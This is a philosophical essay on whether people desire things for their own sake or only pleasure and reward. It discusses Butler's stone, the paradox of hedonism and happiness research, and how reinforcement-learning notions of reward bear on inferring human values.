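# Do People Desire Things for Their Own Sake, or Only Reward? Intrinsic Desire, Pleasure and the Inference of Human Values

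## Intrinsic desires, pleasure and reward

People want many things, such as food, money, news of an old friend or a finished piece of work. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people want any of these for their own sake, or whether every desire is ultimately a desire for pleasure. More recently, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have joined the argument because they have learned much about how reward shapes what animals and people pursue.

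A father whose daughter is seriously ill wants her to recover. We can ask what he wants, and we can also ask what caused him to want it and what keeps him wanting it. The answer to the first question is a possible outcome, such as her recovery or his own relief. The answer to the second is a set of causes, which might include evolution, his upbringing, years of pleasure in her company, or whatever happens in his brain when she laughs. It is easy to treat these causes as an account of what he wants, and much of the dispute about pleasure and reward is about whether doing so is legitimate.

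### What a desire is for

Most theories treat a desire as a desire for a state of affairs, that is, for some way the world could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might want to possess a cup or to drink one, soon or merely someday. If only drinking a cup soon would fulfil her desire, then that is its object. Some philosophers object that Nora just wants tea, and that an owl can want a vole without any grasp of propositions about voles. That may be right about how people talk, but there is still a fact about what would count as the owl getting the vole. Stating the object of a desire in full is harder, since Nora would feel cheated if the tea turned out to be stale or laced with arsenic. The father's desire is also hard to specify fully (would he count it as recovery if she lived but never walked again?), though such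 details rarely matter to the dispute about pleasure.

Fulfilment, in this sense, means only that the desired thing comes about. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe the usual view that beliefs should fit the world, whereas the world should fit desires. If the daughter is still ill, anyone who believes she is well ought to give up that belief. But nothing is wrong with the father's desire that she be well, and her health ought to change to fit it. This is normally all that philosophers mean when they write that desires "aim at satisfaction".

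But "satisfaction" has a second, more everyday sense, the pleasant feeling a person may have on getting what he wanted, which is better called "gratification". May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, borrows a contrast from the philosopher Bernard Williams between "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" and "desiring one's own satisfaction". Either fulfilment or gratification can easily occur without the other. The daughter might recover in a hospital abroad after her father has lost all contact with her, so that his desire is fulfilled but he gets no gratification. Or a clerk might mix up two patients and wrongly tell him that she is out of danger, which would gratify him even though his desire was unfulfilled.

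### Ends and means

The father also wants the pharmacy to be open, but only because he believes the medicine will help. If he stopped believing that, he would stop caring about the pharmacy's hours. His desire is instrumental. In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) defines a desire as instrumental if and only if the person's only reason for having it is a belief that satisfying it will help satisfy some other desire. All other desires are "ultimate", or more commonly "intrinsic", meaning that the person wants something as an end. A person can have several intrinsic desires, and they can conflict. Desires can also change status over time, as when someone comes to want for its own sake what he once wanted as a means.

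Because that definition says "only", someone can want a thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The encyclopedia entry on desire gives an example close to the father's, in which a parent desires his child's welfare partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep if the child were doing poorly. This desire is intrinsic because it does not depend wholly on the sleep. So evidence of a selfish motive does not by itself rule out an intrinsic desire. If the father admits that he longs for the relief he will feel when the fever breaks, he has admitted to a second desire, but he might still want her to recover without it.

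Suppose the father wants to read to his daughter this evening because he wants to be kind to her. Reading to her is a way of being kind, not a cause of later kindness. Some philosophers therefore classify such desires separately, as "realizer" desires. Garson counts them as instrumental because, on his definition, one desire can promote another either by causing its satisfaction or by being part of that satisfaction. This broad definition suits the debate about hedonism, since a hedonist may well hold that people want health or friendship as parts of their happiness rather than as causes of it.

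### Hedonism and egoism

Psychological hedonism is the claim that people intrinsically desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own displeasure. Psychological egoism is the broader claim that people intrinsically desire only their own good, whatever that consists in. An egoist who is not a hedonist could say that the father ultimately wants to be respected as a parent, or to have someone to look after him in old age. Garson thinks hedonism is the most plausible kind of egoism because it is hard to see why anyone would want power or wealth unless having them felt good.

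Both claims are about what motivates people, not what should, and neither means that people are selfish. May gives the example of a tired person who wants a well-deserved nap that will inconvenience nobody. That desire is for the person's own benefit, but it isn't selfish. Egoists can accept that the father wants his daughter to recover, but they deny that he wants it as an end. Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are the only major philosophers who arguably endorsed egoism outright, and May finds that they mostly assumed it without much argument.

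Egoism is a claim about all intrinsic desires, so a single exception would refute it, even one that is not altruistic. Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate wish is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral, and who might provide in his will for it to take place after his death. His wish does not concern anyone's welfare. If such a man could exist, egoism is not true of all possible people, and if he does exist, egoism is false. But he would not show that people ever want the good of others for its own sake. If the father wants his daughter's recovery as an end, his desire would refute both egoism and hedonism and show that altruistic desires exist.

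### Intrinsic does not mean innate

"Intrinsic" describes how a desire relates to a person's other desires, while "learned" and "innate" describe where it came from. Many desires are both intrinsic and learned. For example, a fan of the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, learned to care about the team but may want it to win and want nothing further from the win.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed one way this could happen, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A baby intrinsically wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence tends to come before both. If the baby notices the connection, it will want her presence as a means. Whether or not it notices, the repeated pairing can also produce a new intrinsic desire for her to be there, through ordinary reward-based learning. On this account, the new desire has a self-interested origin,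 but it is not a desire for her as a means to a full stomach or a dry bottom.

Egoists sometimes appeal to this kind of history. They suggest that infants may begin with desires that concern only themselves, and come to care about other things because those things turned out to serve the original desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) replies with the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Even if he came to care about saving others only because doing so was once connected with his own welfare, he now wants the others to live. Egoists who explain his desire this way concede that he now ultimately wants something other than his own welfare, which they need to deny.

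The online essay *everything you want is learned and that changes everything* claims that no one is born with ready-made wants. It attributes inherited differences between people to "learning hardware", such as one brain finding social rewards more salient and another taking more readily to novelty. This is probably too strong, since newborns seem to want food and gentle touch. But even if it were true, the father could still want his daughter's recovery for its own sake, because a desire acquired at thirty can be as much a desire for an end as one present at birth.

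People could desire things for their own sake even if reward gave them those desires and keeps those desires going. The claim that people desire only reward conflicts with this only if it means that reward is the thing they desire.

### Two kinds of hedonism

Garson makes the same distinction within hedonism. Inferential hedonism, his name for the traditional doctrine, concerns the objects of desire. It holds that all intrinsic desires are for one's own pleasure, and that people want other things because they infer that those things will bring them pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism concerns why desires persist. On this view, intrinsic desires can have any object, but they last only because they are associated with pleasure.

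An inferential hedonist would say that the father wants to feel good and stop feeling dread, and believes that his daughter's recovery will do both. He therefore wants her to recover only as a means, the way he wants the pharmacy to be open. A reinforcement hedonist can grant that he wants her to recover for its own sake. On this view, the desire has lasted through the years because her flourishing has pleased him, and it would have faded without any such pleasure. He doesn't need to have any belief about this.

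The two accounts make different predictions about the father if his pleasure, or his beliefs about it, change. Suppose a doctor convinces him that his own medication will leave him unable to feel pleasure or relief when his daughter gets well. If inferential hedonism is true, he should lose interest in her recovery once he accepts this, unless he can find some other way for her health to bring him comfort. If reinforcement hedonism is true, he should go on wanting it, at least for a time, since his beliefs about pleasure never sustained the desire. Now suppose he still believes that her recovery will delight him, but all the real pleasures connected with her health stop. In that case reinforcement hedonism, rather than inferential hedonism, predicts that the desire will die away.

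"Associated with pleasure" has to cover more than getting what one wants, because people can keep desires that are never fulfilled. Someone may want world peace all their life without seeing it, and a monk may have a lifelong desire for sex that he never acts on. Garson answers that imagining the fulfilment of a desire can also be pleasant, and that this pleasure sustains the desire too. The father may have had no good news for months, but he pictures his daughter running about the garden. The view can also account for a person who enjoys imagining revenge but knows they would not enjoy taking it. However, including imagined fulfilment makes the view harder to test, since a critic who points to a desire that brings no pleasure must also rule out pleasant daydreams.

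Still, as Garson acknowledges, the view would be false if some process in the brain both caused pleasure and strengthened desires, and the pleasure played no part in the strengthening. His argument for the view, which relies on the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's theory of what pleasure is for, does not rule out this possibility.

Philosophers also disagree about what would follow if reinforcement hedonism were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism, an egoist could in principle support egoism by showing that desires for other things soon fade once their link with the person's own welfare is broken, though no evidence for this has turned up. Garson accepts that desires depend on pleasure in a similar way, but denies that this makes pleasure their object. He seems to be right, since someone's belief that it is raining may depend on working eyes but is still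 about the weather.

### Four things called "reward"

Reinforcement learning is the study, mostly within computer science, of how a learner can improve by trial and error when its only guidance is a score. The learner acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each situation produces. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward over time.

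Most such learners also keep estimates of how much reward a situation leads to. These are learned values. In the usual notation the value of a situation $s$ is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards to come, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Imagine a corridor of rooms A, B and C, with a fourth room, D, at the end. Entering D gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, and nothing else gives any. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and a learner that always walks towards D, room C has a value of 10, B of 9 and A of 8.1. None of these three rooms produces any reward. A learner starts out ignorant of the values and corrects its estimates by prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Once it has learned them, it will head from A to B without hesitation,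 and an onlooker who saw only that step might conclude that B was the prize.

Some researchers think this vocabulary covers purposes in general. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes the "reward hypothesis" that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. The survey notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. It also depends on what one means by "reward", since the word is used for at least four different things.

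In everyday speech, a reward is a prize, something out in the world. Neuroscientists often use the word this way too. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the classic experiments, in which the reward is a squirt of liquid or a piece of food that the experimenter controls. People also use "reward" for a pleasant experience, such as the father's relief when the test results come back clear.

The brain also has a teaching signal, which is activity that strengthens or weakens whatever led up to it. Researchers have linked it above all to neurons that release dopamine and appear to carry prediction errors. As Butlin explains in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, an organism has to generate this signal itself, by working out from what it perceives how rewarding a situation is. How pleasure relates to the signal is uncertain. The philosophy blog post *Pleasure and Desire* counts signals about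 sugar and fat that travel from the gut to parts of the brain below the cortex as unconscious pleasure. Others would call these signals reward and deny that they involve pleasure.

Finally, a reward can be the output of a function in a model. An engineer writes a reward function to get a program to behave as desired, and a scientist may fit one to a person's choices to predict them. Butlin uses "reward function" for an innate disposition in people to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food and injury would count from the start, whereas ice cream and particular friendships get their value later. He adds that people may have several such functions, or none that fits the theory.

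The remark that the father "only wants reward" could mean four different things. If reward means a prize, the prize is his daughter's recovery, and the remark doesn't deny that he wants her to recover. If it means a pleasant experience, the remark is psychological hedonism. If it means a signal carried by dopamine neurons, the remark is hard to believe as an account of what he wants, since he may never have heard of them, although it could be a garbled account of how he came to want it. If it means a high score on a function that fits his choices, the remark leaves open what he wants, because a modeller can write "daughter well" into the function as easily as "father pleased". The word "reward" is clearest when reserved for the signal that drives learning, with "prize" and "pleasure" used for the other things.

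This matters for inferring what people value. Butlin points out that an AI system could learn from people's choices, desires, pleasures or reward functions, and the life it would recommend may depend on which of these it uses. The learner in the corridor shows how the inference can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a common method of estimating reward from choices can count learned value as reward. A system built on that estimate would pursue means as if they were ends.

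## Is pleasure the only thing we desire for its own sake?

If psychological hedonism is true, the father is mistaken when he thinks he wants his daughter's recovery for its own sake. In *Psychological Egoism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) collected the usual arguments for hedonism and complained that they seldom include experiments or surveys, even though hedonism is a factual claim.

### The case for hedonism

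Feinberg argues that a motive is selfish only because of what it aims at. Some people claim that everyone is always selfish, since people always act from their own motives. Feinberg replies that this premise is a tautology, because nobody could act on anyone else's motives, and that it doesn't show what those motives aim at.

A better argument is that getting what we want usually pleases us, so perhaps pleasure is what we were pursuing. Feinberg points out that pleasure often doesn't follow, and that people sometimes get what they most wanted and feel nothing, or feel worse. He adds that even a perfect correlation would not prove that pleasure was the goal. In an example he borrows from the psychologist William James, an ocean liner burns coal on every Atlantic crossing, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. James also rejected hedonism, and his *Principles of Psychology* (1890)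 has a section headed "Pleasure and pain are not the only springs of action".

The liner example shows that the inference is invalid, but a hedonist could reply that an invalid inference can still make its conclusion probable. If a man leaves the bakery every morning with a roll, he probably went in for the roll. We don't conclude that the liner sails in order to burn coal, because we already know why it burns coal and what the voyage is for. To dismiss the hedonist's inference in the same way, we would need another explanation of why pleasure so regularly follows success, and Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century Anglican bishop, offered one.

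It also matters what "pleasure" means. Feinberg distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as a sweet taste or the warmth of a bath, from gratification. He thinks that hedonism about sensations is plainly false. He has occasionally gone to an expensive French or Chinese restaurant for the sake of the taste, but when he is very hungry he usually just wants the steak and potatoes. He also finds it incredible that the Christian martyrs were pursuing pleasant sensations when they went to face the lions. (The martyrs are a weaker example than they look, since they may have expected heaven.)

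Feinberg argues that hedonism about gratification can't be stated without a regress. If people desire only the satisfaction of their desires, and those desires are also only for satisfaction, then there is never anything to satisfy. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks gratification is the only thing people want at all. But most hedonists accept that people also want other things, such as steak and potatoes, though only as means. Fulfilling those desires could produce the gratification and so stop the regress.

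Hedonists can also appeal to simplicity. One ultimate motive would explain why people work hard (to please the boss), return lost wallets (to avoid guilt) and thank their hosts (to avoid disapproval). May answers that simplicity is at most a way to choose between theories that are otherwise equally good, and quotes David Hume's remark that the love of simplicity has been "the source of much false reasoning in philosophy". Hedonism is also not clearly simpler. It requires fewer ultimate desires but more beliefs, because a person must believe that each thing he wants will bring him pleasure. If the father simply wants his daughter to be well, he needs no such belief.

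The argument from self-deception is harder to dismiss. People often hide their motives from themselves. A donor who thinks he cares about the poor may really want gratitude, and someone who makes a sacrifice may want to think well of himself. If we are wrong about our motives this often, we might be wrong whenever we think we have an unselfish one. Feinberg concedes that this argument contains no logical mistake, but he thinks moving from "often" to "always" requires far more evidence than anyone has produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar reply about the soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Perhaps he did it to escape years of guilt, but there is no reason to think every such case is like this. Besides, he might feel guilty only because he already cared about doing what was right.

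Still, self-deception weakens the most natural reply to hedonism, which is that it is obviously false. Hume asked what interest a mother could have in view when she ruins her health nursing a sick child, and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the task. Hedonists need a plausible explanation of cases like this. But May notes that psychologists generally think people cannot reliably report many of their own motives. If so, the father's sincere statement that he wants nothing for himself is only weak evidence that this is true.

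### Butler's stone

Butler's argument appears in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He observed that we could get no more enjoyment "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone" unless we had an appetite for one rather than the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober later named the argument "Butler's stone". Broadly as Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs it, it goes:

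1. Some things please us because we already wanted them, and would not have pleased us otherwise.
2. So, in these cases, we had a desire for the thing itself, and not only for the pleasure of getting it.
3. So pleasure is not the only thing we desire for its own sake.

"Thing" has a very wide sense here. It covers anything other than one's own pleasure, including a nap or another person's good health.

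Feinberg applies the argument to a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger in a coach that selfishness prompts all good deeds. As they crossed a bridge over a swamp, they saw a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were stuck in the mud and about to drown. Lincoln stopped the coach, ran back and lifted the piglets out. When the passenger asked where the selfishness came in, Lincoln answered that this was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying.

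Feinberg thinks this answer is self-defeating. If Lincoln had been indifferent to the pigs, leaving them would not have troubled him and saving them would not have relieved him. He got peace of mind from the rescue because he already wanted the pigs to be safe. The same seems true of the father, whose relief at good news about his daughter would be hard to understand if he didn't care how she was.

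### Sober's objection

Sober accepts, for the sake of argument, that the pleasure depends on a desire for something else. He objects that this does not tell us whether that desire is intrinsic or instrumental. A hedonist can agree with everything Butler claims about the pleasure and add an earlier step:

desire for peace of mind → desire that the pigs be safe → rescue → peace of mind

On this account, Lincoln did want the pigs to be safe, and fulfilling that desire did give him peace of mind. But he had the desire only because he expected its fulfilment to bring him peace of mind. The step from 2 to 3 in the numbered argument fails because someone can want a thing itself and still want it as a means. The father also wants the pharmacy itself to be open, not some feeling about it, but nobody would conclude that he wants this as an end.

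The objection requires only that the expectation of pleasure come before the desire, so the pleasure itself can still come afterwards. Tilley's reconstruction centres on this point. To refute hedonism, Butler must show that at least one desire for an external thing did not arise from an expectation of pleasure. His premise is about when the pleasure itself arises, so it cannot rule out an earlier expectation.

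Feinberg might ask why Lincoln would expect to be miserable unless he cared about the pigs for their own sake. But people can find something disturbing without caring about it in that way. A man may get out of bed to fix a dripping tap only because the noise bothers him. Perhaps Lincoln had learned that the sound of an animal in distress would bother him for hours. This doesn't show that Lincoln was right about himself. If he would have turned down an equally easy way to forget the pigs, that would suggest he wanted more than peace of mind, but we can't tell from the story whether he would have.

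Butler's premise also fails if it is about all pleasures. Someone may bite into what he takes to be plain bread, find it sweet, and enjoy the sweetness without having wanted it. Tilley gives the examples of a cool breeze and a colourful sunset. May, following Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, adds relief from a headache, which people seem to want for itself. This is why the first premise above begins with "some". Unexpected pleasures also help the hedonist by showing how a desire for an external thing might begin. A child who has never wanted honey tastes some, enjoys it, and from then on wants honey because she expects to enjoy it again.

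### Attempts to rescue the argument

One way to rescue the argument is to show that the expectation of pleasure could not come before the desire. Lord Kames, a Scottish judge and philosopher, tried this in 1751. He argued that a person's expectation of enjoying a kind deed must come from wanting to do it, since without that desire there would be nothing to enjoy. Tilley replies that there are other grounds for expecting pleasure. A man who has never cared about gardening might believe a friend who tells him he would love it, and might start to want a garden for that reason. He will enjoy the garden only if he comes to want one, but he can expect to enjoy it before he does.

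Tilley then tries to improve Kames's argument, but the new version fails too. It says that people may be able to guess that something will please them before they want it, but cannot have strong evidence that it will. That would be enough for the argument to work if some of the expectations behind our desires are strongly supported from the moment they arise. But suppose someone has enjoyed dozens of things that closely resemble a new one, and the ways the new one differs have never spoiled a pleasure before. She then has strong evidence that she would enjoy the new thing, even if she does not yet want it.

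Other philosophers, including H. M. Zellner and Peter Nilsson, suggest that Butler was attacking a different view, that every desire is literally a desire for pleasure. On this view, a man who says he wants a new watch really wants only the pleasure he connects with owning one. Tilley calls this reductive hedonism, and notes that it is hard to find anyone who has clearly endorsed it in print. He argues that Butler's stone does not refute this view without begging the question. A reductive hedonist will read "a desire for food" as "a desire for the pleasure connected with food", and Butler's premise, read that way, no longer implies that anyone desires food itself. Insisting on the ordinary reading assumes what the reductive hedonist denies, although the argument may well persuade people who have not made up their minds.

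May considers a stronger premise, that the benefit we get from helping others always comes from an ultimate desire for something other than our own benefit. The conclusion would then follow, but no egoist would accept this premise, because it amounts to denying egoism. The premise also seems false, since people sometimes help others purely for their own advantage and do benefit.

Tilley thinks the argument is also valuable because it answers the inference from the regular connection between success and pleasure. Hedonists explain the connection by supposing that we desire only what we expect to please us, and are good at predicting what will. But if Butler's first premise is true, at least some of the pleasure comes from fulfilling the desire, whatever produced that desire. A father who wanted his daughter's recovery for its own sake would also be delighted by it, so his delight is no evidence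 that he wanted delight. Hedonists needed to rule out this alternative explanation, which plays the same role as our knowledge of why liners burn coal. Tilley finds Butler's premise plausible but does not defend it.

He also mentions, without pursuing it, the suggestion that hedonism explains poorly why some things please us more than others. Hedonists can easily say why food pleases us more than stones do, since food tastes good, but they have more trouble with a hockey fan. If he enjoys his team's wins only because he wants them, and wants them only because he expects to enjoy them, it is hard to see why he didn't choose the other team. A hedonist could say that he first enjoyed the noise and company at games, and then came to expect pleasure from wins too. That may be true, but hedonists would need a similar explanation for every interest people have. This counts somewhat against hedonism,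 though Butler's admirers have claimed that he showed much more.

### The paradox of hedonism

Many writers have noticed that people who pursue happiness tend not to find it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did most to popularize this observation as "the paradox of hedonism". Feinberg turns it into an argument with an imaginary man called Jones, who has no curiosity and no interest in nature, art, sport, politics, religion or other people. His one overwhelming passion is to be happy. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to fail, because happy people get their happiness from pursuing other things for their own sakes. Since some people are happy, he concludes that some people desire things other than their own happiness, and that hedonism is false.

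May answers that the paradox threatens only the advice to care ultimately about oneself. Psychological hedonism isn't advice, and it could be true even if its truth made people miserable. This is right about the paradox as people usually state it, but Feinberg's version adds the premise that some people are happy. If hedonism implied that everyone is like Jones, and nobody like Jones could be happy, the existence of happy people would refute it.

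But hedonism does not imply that everyone is like Jones. Feinberg's Jones ultimately wants only happiness, but he also enjoys almost nothing, which would probably make anyone unhappy. Another person who ultimately wants only to be happy might love music, swimming and the company of her friends. She would seek these things out as sources of pleasure, and she would not obviously fail to find it. Feinberg would say that she can't enjoy them unless she values them for themselves. But this is again the strong version of Butler's premise, and an unexpected sweet taste shows that not all enjoyment works that way.

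A person might do badly if she kept checking whether she was enjoying herself. But she can ultimately want pleasure without thinking about it all the time, just as a plumber who works only for money can spend the day thinking about pipes.

### Does valuing happiness make people less happy?

In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) tested part of the paradox. They first surveyed 59 women in Denver with a seven-item questionnaire on how much they valued happiness. Among women whose lives had recently been less stressful, those who valued happiness more had a worse balance of positive to negative moods (a standardized slope of −0.75), were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression. There was no such relationship among women under high stress. This fits the psychologists' explanation that people are disappointed when they have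 every reason to be happy and aren't. But the survey can't show whether valuing happiness or being unhappy came first, and unhappy people will naturally agree with one of its items, "I would like to be happier than I generally am".

Their second study was an experiment with 69 women. Some read a fake newspaper article on the benefits of being happy, while the others read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute clip of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a husband losing his wife. The article on happiness made women respond less positively to the happy clip but made no significant difference with the sad one. Women who had read it also reported more disappointment with their feelings during the happy clip (3.1 against 1.7 on a nine-point scale). Only 35 women saw that clip, so the result needed confirmation from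 larger studies.

Later work suggests that the damage comes from worrying about happiness rather than from wanting it. *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) used five samples, with 1,815 people in total, to separate two attitudes that the original questionnaire had combined. "Aspiring to happiness" means treating it as a very important goal, and "concern about happiness" means judging how happy one is and being upset by the answer. Across the three samples used to compare these attitudes with well-being, the average correlation with overall well-being was −0.44 for concern and −0.05 for aspiring. The pattern was similar when two of the samples answered again six months later. In one of these, 159 women also kept diaries for eight days, and those with more concern felt worse about their own feelings during the best event of the day. These findings are all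 correlational, so low well-being might partly cause the concern.

The largest study is Huang's *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?* (2024), which followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. According to Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research untangles the links between valuing happiness and well-being*, participants rated how important happiness was to them as a guiding principle in life. Those who generally rated it higher were more satisfied with their lives, the opposite of what we would expect from the paradox. But when people came to value happiness more than before, their life satisfaction was no different a year later, and they had more positive and more negative emotions.

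How people pursue happiness from moment to moment seems to matter too. *One Size Does Not Make All Happy* (Sahdra, Shin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,251 short surveys that 167 mostly young people filled in during their daily lives. Clinging to enjoyment consistently reduced a person's happiness. Giving priority to positive experiences went with greater happiness in one group of participants, but had no direct benefit in another, where it also led to more clinging.

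These findings suggest that monitoring one's happiness can be self-defeating, but they don't support the claim that wanting happiness is. They bear only indirectly on Jones, because the questionnaires measure how much people value happiness, not whether they value anything else as an end. One item comes close to measuring this. It is a statement that the respondent values things only insofar as they affect his or her personal happiness. Zerwas and colleagues counted it as part of aspiring to happiness, and people who scored high on that scale had about the same level of well-being as anyone else. This is weak evidence against Feinberg's prediction, because the scale has three other items and people can agree with the statement without it being true of them.

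## Do we desire the satisfaction of our desires?

Another argument for egoism starts from the fact that people act on their own desires. According to this argument, whenever they act they are trying to satisfy a desire of their own, so they are always seeking their own satisfaction. If this is right, the father who sits up all night beside his daughter's bed does so for his own satisfaction.

If "satisfaction" means fulfilment throughout, the father is trying to bring about his daughter's recovery, and the conclusion is only that people who act on a desire try to get what they desire. Feinberg compares this with "a rose is a rose", from which nobody could learn any botany. If the word means gratification throughout, the conclusion is a substantial claim about human motives, but nothing supports it, because the father can act on his own desire without acting to get a pleasant feeling. The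 argument seems convincing because people who act on their desires are obviously trying to satisfy them in the first sense, while "seeking my own satisfaction" sounds selfish in the second.

The word "own" causes the same confusion here as in the claim Feinberg rejected, that everyone is selfish because everyone acts from their own motives. May quotes the twentieth-century philosopher C. D. Broad, who accepted that "all impulses belong to a self" but denied that any of them aims at the general happiness of that self. Broad's denial may go too far, since people sometimes want to be happy. But a person's desire can still be about someone else, such as a daughter.

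### Could a desire aim only at its own fulfilment?

An egoist might give up on gratification and claim that what people ultimately want is to have their desires fulfilled, whatever those desires are. The trouble is that a desire needs an object to settle what would fulfil it. If $D$ is the father's desire that his daughter recover, then $D$ is fulfilled if and only if she recovers, and a doctor can find out whether she has. But suppose $D$ is a desire only for its own fulfilment. Then the condition becomes

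$$D \text{ is fulfilled} \iff D \text{ is fulfilled},$$

which is true whatever happens. No event would count as fulfilling $D$ or as frustrating it, so someone who had only this desire would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. More desires of the same kind wouldn't help. If a husband wants only to eat wherever his wife wants to eat, and she wants only to eat wherever he does, they will never choose a restaurant.

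Feinberg's regress ("Satisfaction of what?") is a stronger objection here than it was against hedonism. Fulfilment is just the desired thing coming about, not a feeling that steak and potatoes could produce, so there must first be something that is desired.

People can still have a general wish for their desires to be fulfilled. Before an operation, a patient might tell his brother, "Do whatever I would have wanted." But the brother can follow this instruction only because the patient also wants particular things, such as to die at home or to have his dog looked after.

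### John Clarke's argument

John Clarke, master of the grammar school in Hull, offered a more careful argument for hedonism in 1726. He was answering Francis Hutcheson, who believed that people can want the happiness of others for its own sake. Tilley (2015), in *John Clarke of Hull's Argument for Psychological Egoism*, reduces the argument to three steps:

1. If we desire something, we are uneasy about lacking it.
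2. If we are uneasy about lacking something, we regard it as a source of pleasure.
3. So if we desire something, we regard it as a source of pleasure.

Clarke took the first premise from John Locke, who thought introspection made it evident. The second premise is plausible if "pleasure" includes relief from even the slightest discomfort, since anyone who is uneasy about lacking a thing will expect the uneasiness to stop when they get it. Robert Stewart objected that Clarke needs a weak sense of "uneasy" in one premise and a strong sense in the other. Tilley answers that the weak sense works in both if we read "pleasure" this broadly.

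Tilley himself raises two objections. The first premise is doubtful, because when he reads about a distant person trying to make the world's largest popcorn ball, he wants her to succeed but detects no uneasiness in himself. More importantly, the conclusion isn't hedonism. The father may regard his daughter's recovery as a source of pleasure, since it would end his dread, and still want it for its own sake. To get hedonism, Clarke would have to conclude that we desire things *because* we regard them as sources of pleasure. That would require a stronger second premise, that anyone who is uneasy about lacking a thing wants it for the sake of pleasure, and uneasiness alone gives us no reason to believe this. Textbooks often warn against this mistake without naming anyone who made it, and Tilley offers Clarke as a real example.

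Hutcheson replied in 1728, probably with Clarke in mind. He accepted that desires generally make us uneasy and that fulfilling them brings some joy. But he argued that the uneasiness "cannot be a Motive to that Desire which it presupposes", because there is no uneasiness to relieve until we have the desire. He also denied that we form desires for the sake of the joy. The stronger the desire, the greater the joy of fulfilling it, so if joy were the aim, we might want to turn over a straw as violently as we want wealth or power.

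A hedonist can reply to both points. Even if relief can't explain how the father came to care, he might now be acting only to end his dread. And perhaps the reason nobody longs to turn over straws is that people can't choose what to desire. We can test these replies by imagining that people could change their desires at will.

### Pills that change desires

If a doctor offered the father a pill that would make him indifferent to his daughter, taking it would end his dread. It would also leave him with no unfulfilled desire about her, since he would have no desire about her at all. If he wanted only relief, the pill would be as good as her recovery, and quicker. Most parents would surely refuse it, and the obvious explanation is that it would not help the child.

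A hedonist could answer that the father would miss out on the pleasure of her company in later years. Suppose, then, the doctor adds that the pill will also give him a passion for model railways, which will please him at least as much. Few fathers would probably change their minds. But if nurses would look after the girl just as well without him, he might refuse the pill only because he wants to go on being a loving father, and an egoist could count that as part of his own good. If the pill would lower her chances of recovery, say because he would stop getting up at night to give her the medicine, his refusal is better evidence that he wants her to recover.

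A smoker, by contrast, may be delighted with a pill that removes his craving. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then, so he would lose nothing if the desire went away. The father, however, wants his daughter to get well whether or not he still cares by then.

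In an appendix to the same book, Parfit imagines offering to make you addicted to a drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which you could fulfil at once from a lifetime's supply. The desire would become painful if you left it unfulfilled for an hour, but otherwise neither it nor the drug would be pleasant or unpleasant. Few people would accept the offer. Parfit was criticizing the theory that a life goes better the more fulfilled desire it contains, but the example also counts against the claim that people want fulfilment as such, since anyone who did should welcome thousands of strong desires that are certain to be fulfilled. Hedonists can easily explain the refusal, because the addiction brings no pleasure.

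Suppose someone offers a pacifist a pill that will make him want to kill people, as in the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi. The pill would replace his desire for world peace, which will almost certainly be frustrated, with a desire he could fulfil fairly easily. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He would be content with the murders afterwards, but he judges the change by the desires he has now. People do sometimes take on new desires deliberately, for example by trying to get interested in running, but usually for the sake of something they already want, such as better health.

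These are guesses about what people would do, and a hedonist might say that the father and the pacifist refuse because the offers horrify them. Hedonists give the same reply to the experience machine.

### Desires whose fulfilment we will never know about

Williams imagines a madman whose will provides for a chimpanzees' tea party in a cathedral. He will be dead when it takes place, so if he expects no afterlife, he can't be hoping to feel joy or relief then. (The afterlife matters because Clarke allowed that the pleasure we pursue may come in the next world.) Ordinary people also make wills, and some plant oaks that won't be fully grown in their lifetimes.

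A hedonist can say that the madman enjoys thinking about the party now, but a false belief that it will happen would give him the same enjoyment. Suppose he must choose between two arrangements. In one, the party will take place, but a hypnotist will convince him that it won't. In the other, there will be no party, but he will die certain that there will be one. If he wanted only pleasant thoughts, he would choose the second.

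The father could face the same kind of choice. Either his daughter recovers abroad while he spends the rest of his life believing that she died, or she dies while he receives cheerful letters forged in her name. If he chooses her recovery, he knowingly chooses years of grief for himself.

### The experience machine

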